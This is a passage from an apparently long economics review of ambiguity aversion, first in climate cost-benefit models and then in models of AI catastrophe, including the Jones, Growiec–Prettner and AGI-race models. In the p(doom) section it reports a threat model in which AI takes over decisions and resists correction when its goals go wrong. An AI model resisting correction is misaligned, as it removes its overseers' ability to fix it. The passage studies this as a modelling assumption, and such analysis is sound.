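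One explanation is that people judge laboratory bets in isolation from the rest of their wealth, in which case we can learn little from these bets about decisions that affect all of it. Another is that ξ falls as stakes rise. If the premium stays at 10 percent, a gamble large enough to double consumption implies a ξ of about 2 rather than 7, but nobody can run this experiment with real stakes.

Climate change also mainly threatens losses, and its worst outcomes are thought to be unlikely. The growth gamble offers a gain, with an average probability of one half. In the insurance experiments that Machina and Siniscalchi review, people's ambiguity aversion depended on how likely the loss was. A degree of ambiguity aversion fitted to the growth gamble may therefore be too high or too low for an unlikely disaster.

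### The same number means different things in different papers

To interpret a reported degree of ambiguity aversion, the reader needs to know which value makes the planner neutral towards ambiguity and what the ambiguity function applies to.

| Study | Example of a reported value | Neutral value | What the parameter applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gierlinger and Gollier | 5 to 10 | 0 | Expected utility at a future date |
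| Millner and colleagues | 10 | 0 | Expected utility of future consumption |
| Berger and colleagues | 10 | Equal to risk aversion | The certain consumption equivalent to each expert's forecast |
| Lemoine and Traeger | 100 | 2 | Welfare with and without tipping, each year |
| Jensen and Traeger | 80 | 0 | Expected future welfare, each year |
| Barnett and colleagues | 1 | Infinite | Penalty for distorting probabilities |

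The ξ that corresponds to a μ of 10 in Berger and colleagues' study depends on risk aversion, η. Under the earlier conversion formula, μ = η + ξ|1 − η|, ξ is 8 when η = 2, but ξ is 2 when η = 4, and ξ is 0, meaning no ambiguity aversion, when η = 10.

The conversion may also matter for Ju and Miao's 8.864. Economists who separate risk aversion from the willingness to shift consumption between periods usually apply the ambiguity function to certainty equivalents, as Berger and colleagues do. On that scale, with a risk aversion of 2, 8.864 corresponds to a ξ of about 6.9. This is even closer to the gamble result than it appears from the two published numbers, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, because the gamble result depends on the chosen stake.

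Barnett and colleagues' scale is reversed, so a planner with a penalty of 5 is less cautious than one with a penalty of 1.

The choice of aversion parameter also depends on the length of the model's time step. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) shows how to rescale aversion parameters so that their effect does not vanish as the time step shrinks to zero. Suppose that the penalty for ambiguity is proportional to the variance, and that the planner's uncertainty about average annual growth has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If she evaluates 30 years in one step, the error accumulates to 30 points, with a variance of 900. If she treats each year's error as a separate draw and adds up 30 yearly penalties, the total variance is only 30. With yearly steps, she would therefore need a parameter 30 times as large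 to be equally cautious.

This makes Jensen and Traeger's value of 80 hard to judge. Someone with a ξ of 80 would accept certain growth of 3.3 percent in place of the growth gamble, which is extreme. Jensen and Traeger call their assumption moderately strong, by comparison with a planner who considers only the worst case. Either description could be fair, because their planner applies the function each year to a small amount of new information.

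### What a plausible range implies for climate policy

For a planner with a risk aversion of 2 (utility −1/c), values of ξ from about 2 to 10 are defensible. The upper end comes from Gierlinger and Gollier, and the lower end assumes that the 10 percent premium also holds for very large stakes. The earlier example with two climate models shows how much this range matters. The premium is again the share of consumption the planner would give up to remove the models' disagreement about the chance of 6 degrees of warming.

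| Ambiguity aversion (ξ) | Premium, Nordhaus's damages | Premium, Weitzman's damages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 0.09% | 4.8% |

Raising ξ from the bottom of its plausible range to the top multiplies the premium by about five, while replacing Nordhaus's damage curve with Weitzman's multiplies it by about 100. Even a ξ of 50, which is hard to defend, gives a smaller premium with Nordhaus's damages than a ξ of 2 does with Weitzman's.

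In the models that solve for the best policy, a plausible degree of aversion has a small effect. In Jensen and Traeger's model, the social cost of carbon rises roughly linearly with ambiguity aversion, so an aversion of 10 would add less than about 50 cents. The increase in Berger and colleagues' model is also small, at 70 cents. These estimates could be too low if the same attitude corresponds to a larger parameter in a yearly model, or if a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would cost more than 20 percent of GDP.

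Other preferences may matter more than ambiguity aversion even when disasters are possible. Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen's *Discounting the Future on Climate Change* added random climate disasters to a climate-economy model and separated risk aversion from the willingness to shift consumption between periods. This separation, together with ambiguity aversion, led to a much higher social cost of carbon than the standard utility function, but risk aversion and the willingness to shift consumption mattered most.

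## Should governments be averse to ambiguity, and have any set climate policy that way?

Decision theorists disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is rational. Its defenders think it can be unreasonable to act on a single probability that the evidence doesn't support. Its critics point out that an ambiguity-averse planner may abandon her plans when news arrives, or pay to avoid hearing it. A government that accepts ambiguity aversion still has to choose a decision criterion, and two respectable criteria can lead to opposite climate policies. The US government's 2010 value for the social cost of carbon used a single probability distribution for climate sensitivity, which left no role for aversion to ambiguity about that sensitivity.

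### Probabilities without evidence

*Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) describes a health official who has to decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine will prevent deaths from one virus but may cause some deaths itself, and nobody knows the probabilities. Savage's axioms require her to act as if she had probabilities, but she could satisfy every axiom with numbers she made up. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational to risk lives on such numbers, and she may have to explain her decision to bereaved parents.

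Gilboa and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between coherence and justification. A person is coherent if her choices fit together as the axioms require, and her beliefs are justified if they rest on data, science and logic. Someone who is certain that smoking is harmless can be perfectly coherent, since no evidence will change her zero probability of harm, but most people would not call her rational. When the evidence is too thin to justify any single probability, the two demands conflict, and it may be more rational to give up some coherence than to invent a number. Gilboa and colleagues do not claim that ambiguity aversion is perfectly rational either, and they think some problems have no perfectly rational solution.

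They also question whether the sure-thing principle is convincing in every setting. Suppose a player can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, or from one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. If she prefers either bet on the known urn to either bet on the unknown one, she violates the principle. But to show her the violation, an economist has to ask her about events such as "black from the known urn and red from the unknown one, or the reverse". She will draw from only one urn, so she will never learn whether that event occurred. A president deciding whether to go to war is in the same position, because nobody will observe the result of the other choice. So is a climate planner, since the world will follow only one emissions path.

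A planner who refuses to pick one probability still has to make choices that the evidence doesn't settle. Under maxmin she must choose a set of distributions, and under the smooth ambiguity model she must choose weights and a degree of aversion. The argument from justification is therefore strong against a number invented from nothing, as in the vaccine example, but weaker against an average of 20 published distributions of climate sensitivity, which reflects at least some evidence.

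### Changing her mind when news arrives

The main case against ambiguity aversion comes from Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a draft of the paper they published as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person would not regret it after someone had explained what it involves. They think Ellsberg's choices look reasonable for a single bet but fail this test once information arrives in stages.

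Their argument applies to the urn in the first section, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Suppose utility is proportional to money. A maxmin player values the bet on black or yellow at 66.7 dollars and the bet on red or yellow at 33.3, so she takes the first. After the draw, someone announces whether the ball is yellow, and she may switch bets.

If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, only red and black remain. The probability of black could now be anything from zero to two thirds, and the probability of red anything from one third to one. She judges each bet by its worst case, so she switches to red. She now holds the bet on red or yellow, which she had valued at half as much as the bet on black or yellow that she gave up.

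If she does not expect to switch bets after the announcement, she can lose money for certain. She would pay a dollar for the chance to bet on black or yellow, then switch to the bet on red or yellow, which she could have had for free. If she does expect to switch, she will pay up to 33.3 dollars not to hear the announcement. An expected-utility player would never pay to avoid information, because she can always ignore it.

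The smooth ambiguity model has the same problem in a milder form. In the first section's example, the player thought there were either 60 black balls or none, with equal probability, and φ was the square root. After hearing that the ball isn't yellow, she gives red and black the same average probability, 50 percent, but she still switches to red solely because of ambiguity aversion. If she foresees the switch, she will pay about $4.50 to avoid the announcement.

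She could instead force herself to stick to her original plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that her choice may then depend on sunk costs. Suppose the maxmin player starts with a bet on red or black, and can pay a fee so that yellow wins as well. She will pay any fee below 33.3 dollars. Her plan is to bet on black if she has paid and on red if she hasn't. Once she hears that the ball isn't yellow, she wins 100 dollars if she names the right colour and nothing otherwise, whether or not she paid the fee. But her plan still makes her choice of colour depend on whether she paid, which economics teachers train students to recognise as a mistake.

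Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the typical choices in Ellsberg's urn problem as a misplaced habit. In everyday life, people who offer bets often know more about the odds than the people they approach, or can change the odds. Avoiding such bets is sensible, and players may carry this caution into a laboratory where nobody can tamper with the urn. On this account, ambiguity aversion makes sense against an opponent but is a mistake when the uncertainty comes from nature. A climate planner's uncertainty comes from nature, although some of the people who supply her estimates may have an interest in what she decides.

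### What consistency costs

Siniscalchi replies to this critique in *Two out of three ain't bad*, arguing that the strange behaviour comes from basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The urn shows one of them. The bet on black or yellow has a known probability only because it covers both colours, so the number of black balls doesn't matter. An announcement about yellow destroys this hedge by separating the two colours. The player who pays to avoid the announcement is protecting the hedge, which makes her behaviour easier to understand. A government would still find such behaviour hard to defend, particularly if it pays for climate research.

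Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics that existing theories fail to explain Ellsberg's choices as rational responses to ambiguity. But he thinks a rational person should aim for robust choices, and that these depend on context and may legitimately violate the standard consistency conditions.

Other theorists keep ambiguity aversion and change the model so that the player never abandons her plan. Hanany and Klibanoff let her discard the distributions that would make her abandon it. In the example with the fee, a player who has paid and hears that the ball isn't yellow must rule out every urn with fewer than 15 black balls, while a player who hasn't paid keeps them all. Both have heard the same announcement, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that only facts should change a person's beliefs.

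*Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) derives a consistent form of maxmin in which the player updates every distribution in her set by Bayes' rule. It works only if the set is rectangular, meaning that if she combines the probability of the news from one distribution with the probabilities given that news from another, the result is always in the set.

The original urn doesn't meet this condition. If there are no black balls, the probability that the ball isn't yellow is one third. If there are 60, a ball that isn't yellow has a one-third probability of being red. Multiplying these two probabilities gives red a probability of one ninth. The opposite combination, with 60 black balls for the first probability and none for the second, gives red a probability of one. To make her set rectangular, the player would therefore have to act as if anywhere from 10 to 90 of the balls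 could be red, although she knows that exactly 30 are. She would then choose the bet on "red or yellow" from the start and never change her mind, but she would no longer make the second of Ellsberg's choices.

The smooth model also has a consistent version, which Klibanoff and colleagues set out in *Recursive Smooth Ambiguity Preferences* (2009). It works backwards, like the criterion in Jensen and Traeger's climate model. The player calculates what each bet will be worth to her after each possible announcement, then averages these values within each model and applies φ to the spread across models. With the same φ and weights as before, the bets have the following values in dollars.

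| Bet | No announcement | Announcement about yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 66.7 | 56.4 |
| Red or yellow | 62.2 | 63.2 |

If she expects an announcement, she chooses red or yellow at the start and keeps to it, so she is consistent. But her best bet is worth 66.7 dollars to her without the announcement and 63.2 dollars with it, so she would still pay about 3.50 dollars to avoid hearing it. How much she values a bet depends on when she learns things, even if the odds and prizes stay the same. Jensen and Traeger's results depend on timing in a similar way.

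Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one, which is close to Gilboa and colleagues' complaint. The dispute leaves ambiguity aversion defensible for a government, but not required by rationality. It is easier to defend for a one-time decision than for a policy that a government will revise for a century as evidence comes in, and climate policy is mostly of the second kind.

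### Opposite advice from two criteria

Gilboa and colleagues mention two common ways to decide without settling on one probability. One is to plan for the worst case, and the other is to keep a default unless there is good reason to change it. Chambers and Melkonyan (2017), in *Ambiguity and the economic rhetoric of climate change*, applied both to climate change and compared them with expected utility.

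The cautious planner uses maxmin. The default-keeping planner follows a criterion from the economist Truman Bewley, under which she leaves the status quo only if the change is better under every probability distribution in her set. These two planners and a third, who maximises expected utility, agree about the discount rate, risk aversion, the damages and the range of probabilities.

The numerical example has a bad case, in which the world warms by more than 5 degrees over the next century, and a good case, in which warming has little effect. Chambers and Melkonyan put the probability of the bad case between 4 and 12 percent, and their expected-utility planner uses 7.5 percent. The damage function is Weitzman's with the rounded coefficient, so the bad case destroys 22 percent of consumption. A climate policy would raise consumption by 20 percent in the bad case and lower it by 2 percent in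 the good one. The policy costs no more today than business as usual, so the discount rate does not affect the comparison.

A small step from business as usual towards this policy is worthwhile if the extra consumption in the bad case, weighted by its probability and by marginal utility, exceeds the loss in the good case. With risk aversion η, the probability π* at which the two are equal satisfies

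$$\frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*} = \frac{0.02}{0.20}\times 0.78^{\,\eta-1}$$

The break-even probability is 8.1 percent for η = 1.5, 7.2 percent for η = 2 and 6.4 percent for η = 2.5. All three lie within the 4 to 12 percent range, so the decision depends on which end of the range the planner uses.

| Planner | Deciding probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 12% | Takes the step |
| Expected utility | 7.5% | Takes it if η is 2 or more |
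| Unanimity | 4% | Stays with business as usual |

These results apply to a small first step. The policy becomes less attractive as the planner adopts more of it, because the world is already better protected in the bad case. For a complete switch, the same numbers give break-even probabilities between 8.1 and 9.3 percent, so the expected-utility planner would refuse at every level of risk aversion in the example. The maxmin planner would still accept, and the unanimity planner would still refuse.

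When scientists disagree more, the maxmin planner becomes keener on the policy and the unanimity planner even more reluctant. This would happen, for example, if the range widened from 4–12 percent to 1–20 percent. At η = 2 and with the original range, if the policy costs 2 percent in the good case, the unanimity planner would take the first step only if the bad case destroyed at least 58 percent of consumption. If that cost fell to 1 percent, she would take the first step without the bad case being any worse.

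Chambers and Melkonyan conclude that none of the three recommendations is truly based on science, and that economists may be using the criteria as "rhetorical devices" to support positions they already hold. But the criteria conflict here only because the scientists' range includes the break-even probability. All three planners would adopt the policy if every estimate were above 10 percent, and none would if every estimate were below 6 percent. A government can check whether the range of estimates includes the break-even probability before it takes any position on ambiguity aversion.

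The unanimity planner's advice also depends heavily on the status quo. Chambers and Melkonyan start from business as usual, so she never acts in their main runs. Had the climate policy already been in force, she would have kept it, because repealing it looks like a mistake at a probability of 12 percent. Under the same criterion, one government would therefore wait to adopt a climate policy while another would keep the climate laws it already had.

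### Adding a parameter to a guess

Another objection is that ambiguity-averse models refine numbers that nobody should trust. Chambers and Melkonyan quote the economist Robert Pindyck, who wrote in 2013 that "we know almost nothing" about the damage function. In his view, the people who build integrated assessment models can do little more than make up a formula and its parameters, and the results give a misleading impression of knowledge. Adding a degree of ambiguity aversion to such a formula could make that impression worse, because the final figure for the social cost of carbon would look as if it accounted for every uncertainty.

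The objection is stronger against using these models to set a price than against using them to find out which uncertainties matter. In the earlier example with two climate models, the choice of damage curve affected the ambiguity premium far more than the degree of ambiguity aversion did. This suggests that evidence about damages at high temperatures is worth more than a better estimate of ξ, and we can learn that without believing either curve. Barnett and colleagues had this kind of use in mind when they called their work quantitative storytelling.

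This reply has limits, because a model can rank only the uncertainties its builder included. Millner and colleagues left out ambiguity about the cost of abatement, so their runs don't measure how much it matters. Pindyck's criticism applies equally to an expected-utility model with a single damage curve, which ignores the disagreement between curves. Berger and Marinacci report that 28 climate scientists, writing in *Science* in 2016, asked for better treatment of uncertainty in integrated assessment models to improve estimates of the social cost of carbon.

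### Official carbon values

An executive order requires US agencies to make a "reasoned determination" that a regulation's benefits justify its cost. Agencies use the social cost of carbon to count avoided emissions as a benefit. The order doesn't specify how to make this determination when scientists disagree about the probabilities.

A US government working group produced a set of values in 2010. According to Chambers and Melkonyan, it reported eight probability distributions for climate sensitivity and considered several of them, but used one, which it calibrated to match the IPCC's 2007 assessment. It then ran the models many times with climate sensitivities drawn from that distribution. This treats uncertainty about climate sensitivity as risk, which Berger and Marinacci describe as the usual practice in policy evaluation.

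The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimates took more account of disagreement because they drew on three damage models. But the agency weighted the models equally and averaged their results. Under this method, a planner's aversion to risk can raise the estimate, but the spread between the models has no separate effect. In January 2025 an executive order disbanded the working group responsible for the earlier values and withdrew its guidance.

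The United Kingdom bases its carbon values on the cost of meeting its emissions targets, so ambiguity about climate damages doesn't enter the calculation. Germany's environment agency does estimate damages, and it publishes separate values that differ in how much weight they give to the welfare of future generations. Neither is an example of a government using ambiguity aversion to set a carbon value, though another government may have done so.

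The IPCC has been more open to other criteria than these agencies. In a passage from 2007 that Berger and Marinacci quote, it warned against maximising net benefits mechanically when nobody can measure the risks precisely, and wanted cost-benefit analysis to be one input among several. It noted that economists were studying how to account for ambiguity but had "no agreed standard". Howard Kunreuther, a lead author of the risk chapter in the IPCC's next assessment, went further in a 2013 article with several colleagues, arguing that expected utility and cost-benefit analysis cannot effectively evaluate climate policies when experts disagree about the probabilities. They recommended robust methods of risk management that do not need agreed probabilities.

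That recommendation covers many methods, including maxmin and minimising regret, and doesn't specify which one a government should use. An observer also can't infer a government's criterion from its targets. Drouet and colleagues found that some cautious criteria favour carbon budgets compatible with 2 degrees, but a government may adopt the 2 degree target because it values future generations highly or because other countries have agreed to it.

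## What do economic models of AI catastrophe recommend, and what would ambiguity aversion add?

The main economic models of AI catastrophe use expected utility, and they already recommend very large spending on safety or, in some cases, not building the technology at all. These recommendations depend mostly on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the planner values human life. Economists have hardly begun to add ambiguity aversion, but the formulas from the climate literature are easy to apply to AI. They show that ambiguity aversion could either greatly increase the recommended spending on safety or remove the case for it.

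### Paying to reduce a one-time risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts by comparing AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than annual GDP per person.

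The planner in Jones's model spends a share s of income on safety every year for T years. At the end of that time, AI either causes human extinction or stops being a threat. The probability of extinction is

$$\delta(s) = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi\,e^{-as}\right]$$

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the part of it that money can remove, and a measures how well spending works. With yearly income set to 1, she maximises

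$$u(1-s) + \left[1-\delta(s)\right]\beta V$$

where βV is the discounted value of the rest of her life. In the main runs she gives no weight to future generations.

The baseline assumes a period of ten years and a 1 percent risk, half of which can be removed by spending. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. An average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption today, or about 122 after discounting and allowing for the ten years that pass. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year.

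Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different parameters, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of them and zero in 33 percent, and it averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. The average rises to 18.4 percent if the planner also values one future generation as large as the present one. Optimal spending is zero when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. This happens if the baseline risk is lowered to 0.1 percent, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

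These numbers appear to contain an error, at least in the March 2025 version. The planner pays for ten years, but the formula counts the cost of only one year. In the baseline, spending 15.8 percent of income for a decade costs her 1.58 years of income and lowers the risk of extinction from 1 to 0.67 percent. That reduction is worth 0.4 years of consumption if her remaining life is worth 122 years of consumption, so she pays about four times what the added safety is worth to her.

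To correct this, multiply u(1 − s) by T. With a risk aversion of 2, as in the paper, the best share then satisfies

$$e^{as} = \frac{a}{T}\,\varphi\,\delta_0\,v\,(1-s)^2$$

where v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. In the baseline v is 122 and a is 6.93. The published formula is the same except that it does not divide by T.

| Risk without spending | Best share of GDP, published formula | Best share of GDP, all ten years counted |
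|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

With the other baseline values unchanged, the planner now spends nothing unless the risk is above about 2.4 percent. In simulations like Jones's, optimal spending would be zero in more than four fifths of cases instead of a third. The correction undermines the claim that a risk of 1 percent justifies large spending. But in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At those levels, optimal spending in the corrected model is still far more than any government spends.

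The average of 8.1 percent would also be the wrong policy for a planner who is unsure of the parameters. Jones solved each simulated case as if the planner knew its parameters, then averaged the answers. A planner who doesn't know them has to choose one level of spending for all the cases. With the full cost counted, her first dollar would buy about 52 cents' worth of safety on average, so she would spend nothing.

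### What would the money buy?

The economist Danial Lashkari raised other doubts about the model in his conference slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (dated 2023, evidently a slip for 2025). He praises the paper for taking on an important question with little data, but points out that Covid's deaths and the cost of preventing them were fairly clear, while AI risk is more speculative and nobody knows exactly what safety spending would pay for. He adds that climate change has more predictable trends and more concrete catastrophes than AI, yet he puts US spending on preventing it at only 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP.

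Lashkari also doubts that a planner can choose safety spending separately from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. He puts total AI investment at about 1 percent of US GDP, so an annual safety budget of 8 percent would have been about eight times as large. Researchers would probably struggle to spend that much usefully, and much of the cost of safety might instead come from slowing or forgoing development.

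Two of Jones's other questions concern what counts as a catastrophe. AI could concentrate political power or cause mass unemployment without killing anyone, and the value of a statistical life doesn't measure such losses. He also asks whether human extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths. If it is, his main calculation undervalues prevention.

### Accepting some risk for faster growth

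Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a planner should accept in return for much faster growth. The title uses the informal term for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They consider transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their account, disaster requires several steps. Transformative AI has to arrive (with probability p₁) and take over the important decisions (p₂). Its goals then have to conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), or it has to start with good goals but resist correction when they later go wrong (p₄). This gives

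$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

Experts who disagree about the steps can disagree much more widely about the result. An expert who puts each of the four probabilities at 20 percent gets 1.4 percent, while one who puts each at 80 percent gets 61 percent.

Growiec and Prettner then compare growth of 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover to 30 percent with one. The planner discounts future utility at 3 percent a year. If her risk aversion is 2, she accepts the takeover only if the risk of immediate extinction is below about one in 100,000. With logarithmic utility, she accepts a risk of up to 45 percent. Even so, she would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction.

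The result for a risk aversion of 2 depends on an assumption about the value of life. With that risk aversion, utility from consumption C is 1 − 1/C, and extinction has a utility of zero. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than extinction. Utility therefore starts at 0.99998 and can never exceed 1, so faster growth can add almost nothing, while extinction would reduce utility to zero.

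Under this assumption, the planner values a year of life at about 47,000 years of consumption. Jones's calibration puts it at about 4.5 years of consumption (10 million dollars spread over 40 remaining years). Starting C at 5.5 instead matches Jones's value and raises the acceptable risk from one in 100,000 to about 10 percent. The result for logarithmic utility changes much less. If a year of life is again worth 4.5 years of consumption, the price of removing a 10 percent risk falls from 87.5 to about 77 percent of consumption.

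Both models find the best policy for a single planner, but competing companies may behave quite differently. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence. When the market is large enough, they race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. In the model, consolidation, regulation of resources or binding commitments can improve welfare in some environments.

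### Adding ambiguity aversion

Some people argue informally that not knowing the probabilities is itself a reason for precaution. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, made this argument in a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). He said uncertainty calls for more mitigation when the worst outcome is extinction, because "there is no chance to learn from failure and try again". He also warned that policymakers may be underestimating the risk.

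The lecture argues mainly from irreversibility and does not use a formal model of ambiguity aversion. An expected-utility planner already counts extinction as the loss of everything that would have followed. Policymakers might also be overestimating the risk, and they don't know how well mitigation would work.

Formal models of ambiguity aversion are still scarce for AI catastrophe. Lashkari wrote down a maxmin version of the problem on one slide but did not solve it:

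$$\max_a\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\left[\pi(a)\,u_E(a) + (1-\pi(a))\,u_N(a)\right]$$

Here, a is the planner's action, Π is the set of probability models she considers, and u_E and u_N are utility with and without the catastrophe.

The solution depends on which models are in the set. Suppose every model uses Jones's baseline for how well spending works, but the risk ranges from 1 to 50 percent across models. The worst model is always the one with 50 percent risk, so with all ten years of cost counted, the maxmin planner would spend 33 percent of GDP a year. An expected-utility planner with an average risk of 5.9 percent would spend 10 percent.

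If the set also includes a model in which the risk is 50 percent and spending does not reduce it, that model is the worst at every level of spending, so the maxmin planner spends nothing. In Jones's simulations, the share of the risk that money can remove also ranges down to zero, so a maxmin planner who took those ranges as her set would spend nothing too.

Alpha-maxmin, which Etner, Jeleva and Raffin applied to carbon taxes, leads to the same division between doubts about the danger and doubts about the remedy. Suppose a donor can either support a charity that is sure to produce 10 units of benefit or help prevent human extinction, where survival is worth 100 units. Her help with prevention would make no difference if humanity would survive without it or die out despite it. She thinks the probability that her help makes the difference is between 0 and 20 percent.

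| What the donor knows | Value of supporting the charity | Value of helping prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Her help would work, but might be unnecessary | 90 to 110 | 100 |
| Her help is necessary, but might not work | 10 | 0 to 20 |

At a probability of 10 percent, an expected-utility donor is indifferent between prevention and the charity in both cases. A donor who puts more than half the weight on the worst scenario chooses prevention in the first case and the charity in the second.

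The example is too simple to guide a real decision. In each case, the donor is certain either that her help would work or that it is needed. A real donor would doubt both, so her worst scenario would be extinction whatever she does, and under pure maxmin she would choose the charity. Alpha-maxmin also uses only the two ends of the range, so it makes no difference whether she thinks 20 percent is much more likely than zero.

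### When a small minority expects disaster

The smooth ambiguity model does use the planner's weights, but models with little weight can still determine her choice if the loss is nearly total. Suppose she gives 90 percent weight to models in which the probability of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent, and 10 percent weight to models in which it is 50 percent, for an average of 5.9 percent. She has logarithmic utility and an aversion to model uncertainty of μ = 10, so the first section's formula for the distorted probability applies. The last two columns show the share of future consumption that she and an expected-utility planner would give up to remove the risk.

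| Share of consumption lost | Distorted probability | Expected-utility planner gives up | Ambiguity-averse planner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 18.7% | 4.0% | 12% |
| 90% | 39% | 13% | 59% |
| 99% | 44% | 24% | 87% |

With a loss of 20 percent, ambiguity aversion makes a modest difference, as in most of the climate models. With a loss of 99 percent, she values the future almost as if the pessimistic minority were right, though her aversion is the same in every row. A lower aversion of μ = 3 would still give a distorted probability of 26 percent in the last row.

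When the loss is this large, the distorted probability is approximately

$$\hat p \approx p_{\max} - \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

where p_max is the minority's probability, w is the weight on the minority, and k is again μ − 1 times −ln(1 − L) for a loss of L. The weight appears only inside a logarithm, so reducing it has little effect. With a loss of 99 percent, cutting the minority's weight from 10 percent to 1 percent lowers the distorted probability from 44 to 39 percent. Cutting it to 0.1 percent lowers it to 33 percent, although the average probability is then barely above 1 percent. The general bound from the climate discussion, 1/w, offers little protection here, because it allows a factor of 1,000.

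An ambiguity-averse planner has to be careful about whom she counts as an expert. Adding one confident pessimist with a weight of one in a thousand could determine her policy, while adding one confident optimist would have almost no effect.

The minority's models also determine which safety measures the ambiguity-averse planner values. Suppose a measure would remove the 1 percent risk in the majority's models but leave the 50 percent risk in the minority's models unchanged. An expected-utility planner facing a 99 percent loss would give up about 4 percent of future consumption for it. The ambiguity-averse planner would give up almost nothing, even though she gives 90 percent weight to models in which the measure works perfectly. She would give up much more for a measure that slightly reduced the risk in the minority's models.

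### How bad is extinction?

Extinction differs from a 99 percent loss because it leaves nobody to consume anything. Logarithmic utility makes a 100 percent loss infinitely bad, so the planner has to assign extinction a finite utility, as in the bounded versions of Weitzman's argument.

One way to choose it is to use the value of a statistical life. If a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption, then with logarithmic utility, losing that year is as bad as losing 98.9 percent of the consumption in it. The last row of the table above is therefore close to extinction for a planner who uses this value and cares only about people alive today. The table below shows results for other values of life, with the same beliefs and μ = 10. In its last row, the value of life is tripled, as Jones does to include one future generation.

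| Value placed on extinction | Equivalent loss of consumption | Expected-utility planner gives up | Ambiguity-averse planner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the usual value of life | 89% | 12% | 58% |
| The usual value of life | 98.9% | 23% | 86% |
| Three times the usual value | 99.9999% | 55% | 99.8% |

Ambiguity aversion makes a large difference in every row, so it could matter more for AI than it does in most climate models. But how much the ambiguity-averse planner would give up also depends heavily on the value placed on extinction. In the middle row, lowering μ from 10 to 3 reduces the share she would give up from 86 to 68 percent. Keeping μ at 10 and halving the value of life reduces it from 86 to 58 percent.

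## Would restricting AI reduce the disagreement about its outcomes?

In most climate models, abatement brings the experts' forecasts closer together because they all expect a cooler world to be safer, so ambiguity aversion favours abatement. Whether it also favours restricting AI depends on the restriction. Not building more capable systems would end disagreement about what they would do, so ambiguity aversion favours this option if experts agree on how the world would fare without them. Slowing development or funding safety research brings the forecasts together only if the most worried experts expect these measures to reduce the risk most.

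### What a restriction gives up

A planner who restricts AI gives up or delays some growth and perhaps some medical progress. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2024, weighed these benefits against the risk of extinction. In the simpler of its two models, society runs a powerful AI for T years. Consumption grows at rate g while the AI runs, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Society should keep the AI running until consumption c satisfies

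$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI adds g to the logarithm of consumption, and it carries a probability δ of losing everything. For the average American today, v is about 6.

Suppose that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries an extinction risk of 1 percent a year. Society should keep using AI until v reaches g/δ, which is 10. If consumption today is 1 and utility is logarithmic, v equals 6 + ln c, so consumption has to rise 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher. Society should then stop after 4.5 years, at a cumulative extinction risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of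 6, so society should never start. Jones made up both yearly risks for illustration.

As in Growiec and Prettner's model, utility has a ceiling when risk aversion is above 1, so even infinite consumption adds little. In the second model, society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and it faces the risk of extinction only once. The table shows the highest extinction risk society should accept. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year.

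| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
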